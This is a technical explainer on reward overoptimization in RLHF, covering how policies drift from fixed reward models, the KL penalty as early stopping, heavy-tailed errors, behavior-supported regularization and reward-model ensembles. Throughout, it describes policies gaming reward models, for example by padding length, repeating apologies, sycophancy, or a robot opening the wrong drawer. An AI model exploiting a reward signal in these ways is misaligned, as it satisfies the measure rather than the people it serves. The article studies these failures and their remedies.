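# Why reward models that read only text lose track of a changing policy: KL penalties, ensembles and later remedies in RLHF

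## What a reward model reads, and how training moves the policy away from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, tone or the readability of a summary, which people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule. Since people cannot read every answer that a training run produces, developers train a second model, called the reward model, on a limited set of human comparisons and use it to give each new answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise these scores.

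The language model changes throughout training, while the reward model usually stays fixed. The reward model learned from text that the language model produced at the start, so it makes more mistakes on the different kind of text it has to score later. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores, including those the reward model gives by mistake. The score can therefore keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimization and first measured it between 2019 and 2022.

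Researchers have since proposed many remedies. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that these remedies rely mainly on "surface semantic information" and do not keep up efficiently with the changing language model. Their alternative, R2M, is a reward model that also takes the language model's internal states as input. To judge their criticism, we need to know what an ordinary reward model takes as input and what goes wrong when training changes the language model.

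Programs can now check the answers to many training tasks, especially in mathematics and coding. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use RLHF with a learned reward model mainly for open-ended conversation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses RLHF as the last of eight stages, to shape the quality of open-ended responses that no program can verify.

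### The three stages of RLHF

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a language model that has already learned to predict text to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the resulting model is a policy, which means it assigns a probability to every possible response y given a prompt x. Reinforcement learning starts from this SFT policy. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, to measure how far later training moves the policy.

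The SFT model lacks a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing text as a reinforcement learning problem in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each action appends its token to the text. All of this is fixed in advance, but for most tasks no rule gives the value of the finished text, so developers have to extract the reward from human data.

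In the second stage, the SFT model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also about fifteen times as long. This comparison alone doesn't show whether accuracy or length explains the preference, so a reward model needs many others in which the more accurate answer isn't the longer one.

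In the third stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In the dialogue experiments of Huang and colleagues, each step used 64 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses to each, and one of the algorithms compared each response's score with the average of the other seven. Most implementations also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. After the update, a slightly different policy writes the next set of responses.

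### From a text to a single score

A reward model is a language model with a different last part. A language model passes its input through many layers, which compute a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the hidden states. Each one draws on the tokens before it, so only the vector of the final token can take in the whole prompt and the whole response. In an ordinary language model, the output layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and put in a linear head, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

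r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the final token's hidden vector, w is the list of weights, and r(x, y) is the score, a single number. Liu and colleagues report that the vector has 4,096 entries in the LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. The score depends on the response only through these 4,096 numbers. Developers usually start with a copy of the SFT model and train the copy and its new head together.

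The annotators supply choices, and the model has to produce scores. The link between the two is an assumption that Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With equal rewards the probability is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

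loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss on a comparison is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, and a single score has no absolute meaning. The formula also assumes that all annotators choose according to one common reward, so the model treats differences in their tastes as noise.

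Huang and colleagues describe ordinary reward models as depending solely on "the semantic representations of a pretrained LLM". A semantic-representation reward model scores a response using only the text of the prompt and response, which its own pretrained language model encodes as a hidden vector. The word "semantic" is a little misleading, because this vector carries much besides meaning. It also encodes length, formatting and favourite phrases, which Huang and colleagues list among the patterns that policies exploit.

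The reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the reply y, not on the policy or the training step. Suppose the policy writes a certain reply to a certain prompt at step 10, when such replies are rare, and writes the same reply at step 1,000, when it writes little else. The reward model gives both the same score. It may have started from the same SFT model as the policy, but reinforcement learning updates only the policy's weights, so the reward model's encoding of that reply doesn't change.

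Reading only text does not fully explain why reward models lose track of a policy. Human annotators can also judge a reply from its text alone, and nobody would want their verdict to depend on which model wrote it. A reward model that was correct on all text would not need to know anything about the policy. It would give each response its true reward however far the policy moved, so raising the score would also raise quality. Lacking information about the policy does harm only when the reward model makes errors and those errors are larger in some regions of text than in others. Such information is useful, if at all, because it shows which errors currently matter or helps to reduce them.

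### Policy shift

Policy shift is the change, during reinforcement learning, in which responses the policy tends to produce. For the reward model it is a change of inputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) sets this out with two distributions over pairs of prompt and response. In the training distribution, the responses come from the reference policy, or from a mixture of policies that developers used to collect comparisons. In the policy-induced distribution they come from the policy as it now is. The paper defines the reward model's error on a single pair as

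e(x, y) = r(x, y) − R(x, y)

where R is the true reward. As long as nobody retrains the reward model, e(x, y) is the same for each text from the first step to the last. The frequency with which the policy writes that text is what changes. A reward model can thus go from a small average error to a large one without any change to itself, because the policy has moved from texts on which it is accurate to texts on which it is not.

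Statisticians call this covariate shift. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, define it as a difference between training and test inputs while the relation between input and output stays the same. In RLHF the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is a person's choice. The definition fits as long as people's preferences between two given responses don't change during the run, which seems a safe assumption over a few days of training.

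RLHF is worse than the textbook case in one respect, because reinforcement learning selects for responses that the reward model misjudges. Of two equally good responses, it favours the one that the reward model overrates. By contrast, a hospital that applies an old diagnostic model to a new group of patients has no reason to expect that the new patients are the ones the model misjudges. Huang and colleagues show a case in which a reward model had learned from its training comparisons to give high scores to responses that contain apologies. The policy came to produce apologies persistently, the scores rose, and the training run collapsed. The reward model had overrated apologies from the beginning, but the error had little effect while the policy wrote few of them.

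### An example with response length

A small invented example makes the mechanism exact. Suppose that the only thing that matters about a response is its length *l*, in hundreds of words, and that its true reward is

R(*l*) = 2*l* − *l*²

The best length is 100 words (*l* = 1), with a reward of 1. Shorter responses leave things out, longer ones ramble, and beyond 200 words the reward is negative. The starting policy's responses have a mean length of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all fall between 20 and 60 words, where longer responses get higher rewards.

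Now let the reward model be a straight line in *l*. The line that fits the true reward best on the starting policy's responses, in the sense of least squared error and with lengths spread evenly to both sides of the mean, is

r(*l*) = 0.15 + 1.2*l*

Fitting to comparisons would give very nearly this slope but would not determine the constant 0.15, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. The constant is included to make the numbers comparable. The reward model is excellent on the starting policy's text. Its error is (*l* − 0.4)² − 0.01, which never exceeds 0.03 between 20 and 60 words. Given a response of 30 words and one of 50, it correctly predicts that people prefer the longer one exactly 56 per cent of the time.

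The slope is positive everywhere, however, so reinforcement learning can only push in one direction, towards longer responses.

| Length in words | True reward | Reward model's score | Score minus true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.64 | 2.07 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 280 | −2.24 | 3.51 | 5.75 |

The policy improves until its responses reach 100 words, and up to that point the reward model is a useful guide, though it already overestimates the reward. Beyond 100 words, the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. At 160 words the policy is only as good as when it started, but its score is more than three times as high. At 280 words (*l* = 2.8) the reward model predicts 3.51, while the true reward is −2.24. By then it also ranks responses wrongly, giving a 290-word response a 56 per cent chance of being preferred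 to a 270-word one when the true figure is 33 per cent.

### Two causes of error

The reward model in this example fails because no straight line fits the true reward at every length. A reward model that could fit the true reward can also fail if it has too little data from the region the policy has moved to. The two causes can produce the same bad score but need different fixes.

Take the shortage of data, and replace the line with a curve, a + b*l* + c*l*². This family contains the true reward, and statisticians call such a model well specified. With unlimited examples from the starting policy, training would find a = 0, b = 2 and c = −1, and the reward model would be correct at 280 words without having met a single response of that length. The trouble is the number of examples this takes. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified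 Covariate Shift*, prove that in the well-specified case ordinary training on the old data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. The excess loss on the new inputs falls in proportion to

Tr(I(new) · I(old)⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of old examples, Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and I(old) and I(new) are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely old and new inputs pin down the parameters. The numerator is large when accuracy on the new inputs depends on something that the old ones barely reveal.

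In the length example, that something is the curvature. If lengths follow a normal distribution and each example is a direct but noisy score, the numerator is 3 for new responses from the starting policy, one for each parameter. For responses of 280 words, which lie 24 standard deviations from the old mean, it is about 166,000. The reward model would need roughly 55,000 times as many examples to be as accurate on these responses as it is on those from the starting policy. More data from the starting policy would eventually remove the error, but collecting a few comparisons of long responses would be far more practical.

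With the straight line, more of the same data would not help, because even ten million comparisons of short responses would give the same slope of 1.2. Gogolashvili and colleagues use the same combination of a quadratic truth and a linear model to illustrate misspecification, and they trace the analysis to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The best fit depends on where the inputs lie only when the model family does not contain the truth, as is the case here. For a policy whose lengths are symmetric around a mean m, in hundreds of words, the best line has slope 2 − 2m. The slope is 1.2 for the starting policy, zero for a policy that averages 100 words, and −3.6 for one that averages 280. Each line is a good reward model for one policy and a bad one for the others, so knowing where the policy is does help here.

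Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this analysis to RLHF. They compare a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses with the one that would best fit the current policy's responses. The first can do no better than the second on the current policy's text, and the two are typically equally good only at the first training step. Reinforcement learning against the first may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data and training.

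How far this applies to real reward models depends on whether they are more like the line or the curve, and the literature disagrees. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large and expressive enough for the well-specified case to be approximately right. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case, but that even a very flexible model can be unable to match the truth, for instance when the truth has jumps and the model is smooth.

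In practice, the distinction between a misspecified model and one that lacks data is probably less sharp than in theory. A network with billions of parameters can represent a curve in length. But on responses of 20 to 60 words, the curve and the line differ by at most 0.03, far less than the noise in human choices, so a network that has seen only such responses may well settle on something close to the line. It then behaves at 280 words as if it were misspecified, although its real problem is a lack of data. Adding more and more comparisons from the starting policy would show whether the error at 280 words goes away, and so which problem the model has, but collecting enough of them is too expensive.

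In both cases the reward model returns a single number, 3.51 for the 280-word response and 0.63 for the 40-word one, with no margin of error to show that the 3.51 is a guess about unfamiliar text. For this reason *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises engineers to look for responses with an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks, and to evaluate the policy with tests other than the reward model that trained it.

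## 2019 to 2022: the KL penalty, and the finding that it acts like early stopping

A reward model's scores don't show when they are unreliable, so the earliest remedy limits how far the policy can move. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on people's choices among story continuations and among summaries. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted a KL penalty from every reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still present this penalty as part of standard RLHF in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

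### The penalized objective and its optimum

The penalty applies to each response y that the policy writes to a prompt x:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the policy as it now is, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the penalty weight, which the developers choose. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, that response loses 4.6β. A response that the policy has become less likely to write gains something. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training therefore maximizes

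J(π) = (average of r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and, in their story tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked annotators to judge. β was awkward to choose because runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy. For some experiments they instead set a target distance, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful sentiment, and had the software adjust β by up to 2 per cent per step to maintain it.

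The policy that maximizes J has a simple form. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both parts of J fit into one average over the policy's responses:

J(π) = −β × average of log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

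and J becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof as a known result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the reward supplies evidence about which responses are good, and a small β makes that evidence count for more.

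The reward enters through an exponential, and so do its errors. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y | x) / π*(y′ | x) = [π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] × exp( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β )

If the reward model overrates y by e and is right about y′, the odds of y against y′ are exp(e/β) times what they would be under the true reward. An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148 when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.05. An error that is the same for all responses cancels out and leaves the odds unchanged.

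A small penalty weight can greatly magnify even slight biases in the comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, so far without training data, that annotators under strain favour certain kinds of response. In its worked example, this bias moves one preference from 50 to 53 per cent, which changes the fitted difference in reward by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. That change multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 3.3 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and by 55 at 0.03. Ziegler and colleagues used these two weights for their summarization tasks, but they had rescaled their rewards, so the comparison is only rough.

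### Measuring the rise and fall of quality

The formula gives the best policy according to the reward model, but it doesn't show how good that policy really is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had already found, using human judges, that optimizing heavily against a reward model makes summaries worse. Measuring the whole curve of quality against optimization with human judges would have been too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in their place.

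This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on instruction-following models. Gao and colleagues defined its score, the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward. They optimized policies only for the proxy reward and recorded the gold reward as well.

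They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

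With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (α_RL − β_RL log d)

The four coefficients come from fitting the curves, and β_bon and β_RL have nothing to do with the penalty weight β. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For reinforcement learning the slope is α_RL − β_RL − β_RL log d, which is zero at

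d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

At its peak, the gold reward is β_RL times d. It falls back to its starting value when d is e (about 2.7) times as large, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Beyond that point, the gold model scores the policy lower than it did before training, although the proxy reward has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, where they say it probably fails. Larger reward models had a smaller β_RL and nearly the same α_RL, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization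 than one with 1.2 billion, but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. They illustrate this with a reward model that always gives longer answers higher scores, like the straight line in the length example.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty weight. Runs with a larger weight settled closer to the initial policy, but gold reward plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve in every run. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized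 run earlier.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training algorithm. The algorithm they used, PPO, already restrains each update relative to a recent version of the policy, which also slows the drift from the initial policy. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. The evidence that the penalty acts like early stopping comes from one algorithm, mostly at its default settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) nevertheless treats it as a general rule in practice, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later compared several penalty sizes in the same kind of synthetic set-up.

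Theory also suggests that a KL penalty should act roughly like early stopping. In an idealized version of training without a penalty, each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. After t steps the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(ηtr), which is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty with weight β = 1/(ηt). Lowering the penalty weight therefore produces the same sequence of policies as training for longer without a penalty. Real training only approximates this update, because it works from a sample of responses and a network can't adjust the probability of each response separately. The quality of the approximation depends on the hyperparameters, which fits the earlier warning.

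In the length example, if the reference policy's lengths follow a normal distribution, multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 0.4 + 0.012/β, in hundreds of words.

| Penalty weight β | Mean length in words | KL divergence in nats | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
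| 0.05 | 64 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 18 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 160 | 72 | 2.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.005 | 280 | 288 | 3.51 | −2.25 |

A weight of 0.02 gives nearly the best possible result. At 0.01 the policy is only as good as it was before training, and at 0.005 it is far worse. Developers couldn't detect this from the reward model's scores, because the mean score rises all the way down the table. They would have to measure true quality at several weights, just as they would have to measure it at several points of an unpenalized run to know when to stop. The reward model is the same in every row, so it overrates a 280-word response by the same amount whether or not the penalty keeps the policy from writing one.

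In this example, the gain in true reward is d(0.17 − 0.02d), which has the form of the best-of-n formula, and the gain in score is 0.17d. The 0.17d term in the true reward is the part that the reward model gets right, and the −0.02d² term comes entirely from its error. Gao and colleagues interpret their β coefficients in much the same way.

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods rearrange the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitute that expression into the loss on human comparisons. This lets them train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods with seven penalty weights and three model sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters. As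 the weight fell and the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. With loose penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. These experiments make it less likely that the peak is an artefact of PPO or of the gold model, but they don't settle whether a penalty and early stopping give the same curve in general.

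### Distance from the reference policy and error in the reward

The KL penalty depends on the policy as it is at each training step, so it does not fit Huang and colleagues' description of earlier remedies as relying mainly on surface semantic information. To compute the penalty, the software runs each response through the current policy and the reference policy, then sums the differences between their log-probabilities for each token. If training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the reward model's score for it stays the same, but its penalty grows by 9.2β.

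The penalty doesn't take the reward model's errors into account. It measures only how far the policy has moved, and those errors may grow quickly in one direction and not at all in another. Suppose people like a certain greeting, the reward model values it correctly, and the reference policy used it in one response out of a thousand. A policy that uses it every time has moved 6.9 nats without meeting any new reward error. That is more than twice the distance from 40 to 64 words, where the score does begin to exceed the true reward. Gao and colleagues argue similarly against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because some changes add distance without affecting the score or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

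The penalty also measures distance from a questionable starting point. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". Yet it measured distance only from the initial policy, while their annotators had compared summaries from several sources, including the initial policy, later policies, various baselines and the people who wrote the original posts. The penalty therefore applied to a move towards human-written summaries, which were in the reward model's training data, just as it did to a move towards text unlike anything in that data. When all the comparisons come from the initial policy, as in some of the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, distance from that policy is also distance from the reward model's training data, and the penalty is easier to justify.

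### When the penalty works

Some of what the KL penalty does would be necessary even with a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximization has a degenerate solution, a policy that gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. Experiments in translation, summarization and dialogue had shown that fluency and variety decline as a policy moves toward that solution. With the penalty, the target is instead a distribution that keeps much of the reference policy's variety. The penalty requires only one frozen model and no new human judgements.

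*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mostly criticizes the KL penalty, but it also gives the best argument that the penalty protects against errors in the reward. It treats the score as true quality plus an error and works out the expected quality of the policy that maximizes the penalized score. The result depends on how often the reference policy's responses have extreme errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error above some size falls at least exponentially as the size grows. If the errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the average error can rise, and the rise goes to zero as the divergence does. If quality is also light-tailed, independent of the error and has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the penalty is weakened. Gao and colleagues had already derived the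 simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Half of every gain in the score is then a gain in quality, however high the score goes, so quality never peaks and there is no overoptimization.

The result reverses when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy. To construct one, they raise the total probability of all responses scoring above some large threshold t to c/t, which raises the average score by at least about c.

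Suppose that scores above t have a probability of 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy writes these responses once in a thousand times, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003 nats for the same gain. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the same construction would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. In the heavy-tailed case, the sum Z(x) is infinite and the formula for π* no longer defines a policy, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

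Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, produced close to normally distributed scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model with seven billion parameters. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would raise the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. These results are fairly good evidence that heavy tails are not the usual problem today, but no search can cover all possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

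If tails are light, the fall in gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. They clearly are not in the length example, because length determines both. Quality can fall even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad responses, and noisy but right on average for mediocre ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings quality back to the average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

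### Measuring from the reward model's own data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference policy with an estimate of how likely a response is under the reward model's training data. The researchers keep the next-token prediction layer that developers normally remove when they build a reward model, and train it on the responses in the comparison data. The model then gives a score for the response and, for each token, an estimate of its probability in the comparison data given the preceding text. A token is unsupported if its probability is zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token. Language models rarely give a probability of exactly zero, so in practice this distinction needs a cutoff.

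The reward model's scores were more reliable for supported responses than for unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues paired responses that policies wrote during reinforcement learning with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, then checked whether the reward model and a gold model agreed about which was better. The two models agreed on 75.91 per cent of the pairs with supported responses and 58.10 per cent of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on. This share measures policy shift relative to the reward model, which the KL divergence from the reference policy cannot do.

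Their training method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), acts on the value function, a network in PPO that estimates how much reward a partial response will lead to. BSPO assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the estimates for supported tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, changes the reward of nearly every response. Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion. Under BSPO, the gold reward kept rising well past the distances from the initial policy at which it began to fall under KL penalties of various weights.

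In the length example, the comparisons contain almost no responses above 60 words, so BSPO would stop the policy near that length, with a true reward of about 0.84. It would never find the better 100-word responses, which a KL penalty reaches if its weight happens to be set to 0.02. The advantage of BSPO is that nobody has to guess how far the policy can safely move. But it does not correct errors on familiar text, where the reward model still disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of the pairs. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

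### Predicting which errors grow

The formula for π* can also show in advance which of the reward model's errors will do harm. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used it for robots whose reward models score camera images, but the mathematics is the same for text. They sort the initial policy's attempts into kinds and ask how the share of each kind changes as the penalty weight comes down from a very large value. For a small step, the relative change in a kind's share per unit of 1/β is

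(mean score of that kind) − (mean score of all attempts)

A type of mistake therefore becomes more common whenever it scores above the average attempt. It doesn't have to score above the correct attempts.

In one task a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent, and most of the rest achieved little. The reward model gave successes a mean score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Because successes and wrong-drawer attempts both scored above the overall mean, training should make both more common, at nearly the same relative rate. After training, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's true measure of success, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by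 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues made such predictions for nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, seven of them before training, and all nine held. They report that Shapira and colleagues (2026) found the same condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and confirmed its direction with best-of-n sampling.

The success rate rose throughout, so a curve of true quality would not have revealed this problem. Early stopping would not have removed it either, because wrong-drawer attempts increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, and gentler optimization only slowed their growth. Changing the reward worked. Luo and colleagues rendered each attempt again in the simulator with the other drawers back in their original positions, and scored the new images with the same reward model. Opening the wrong drawer then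 scored below the average attempt. After training on this reward, successes had risen by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer attempts stayed about the same.

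## 2023: reward-model ensembles, and the errors their members share

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the reward model's errors but does not correct them. Ensembles are meant to reduce the errors themselves. Developers train several reward models, score each response with all of them and combine the scores into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates gets ordinary scores from the rest, so the policy gains little by writing it.

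### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores of k reward models r_1, ..., r_k:

mean: r_mean(x, y) = (1/k) Σ r_i(x, y)

worst case: r_min(x, y) = the smallest of r_1(x, y), ..., r_k(x, y)

variance-penalized: r_pen(x, y) = r_mean(x, y) − λ × (1/k) Σ (r_i(x, y) − r_mean(x, y))²

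The developers choose the weight λ, which sets how much disagreement among the members lowers the reward.

Suppose a phrase adds nothing to the quality of a response. One of five reward models overrates responses containing it by 2 points, and the other four score them correctly. The mean is then 0.4 too high. The variance is 0.64, so with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalized score is only 0.08 too high, and the worst-case score is correct. If all five models overrate the phrase by 2 points, the variance is zero and all three combined scores are 2 points too high.

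Taking the minimum score across the ensemble protects against overrating as long as one member gets the response right, but one member can also hold back a good response by underrating it. The minimum also requires the members' scores to share a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If one member's scores were all 3 points lower than the others', the minimum would nearly always be that member's score, and the ensemble would amount to a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

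### Why disagreement should flag unfamiliar text

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same comparisons about equally well. On text like the training data, these settings have to produce similar scores. On other text their scores can differ, so a wide spread suggests that the data don't determine the answer. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic, because more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in people's choices. If annotators split evenly between two summaries, five good reward models would all predict 50 per cent, with no spread between them.

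The length example supports this reasoning when the reward models are curves of the form a + b*l* + c*l*², which can match the true reward. If five such curves were each fitted to a separate sample of the starting policy's responses, the variance of their scores at 280 words would be about 55,000 times the average on familiar responses. This is the same factor as for the excess loss, because the same formula gives both.

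A year before the work on ensembles in RLHF, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether disagreement among reward models behaves this way. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters in most experiments, on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy had different random starting values in its reward head and was trained on a random half of the comparisons.

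Gleave and Irving first tested active learning, in which software chooses the examples for people to label. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had chosen examples by how much the ensemble's members disagreed, and needed less human feedback in about three quarters of the tasks. In Gleave and Irving's test, an ensemble chose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Choosing those with the most disagreement produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing at random.

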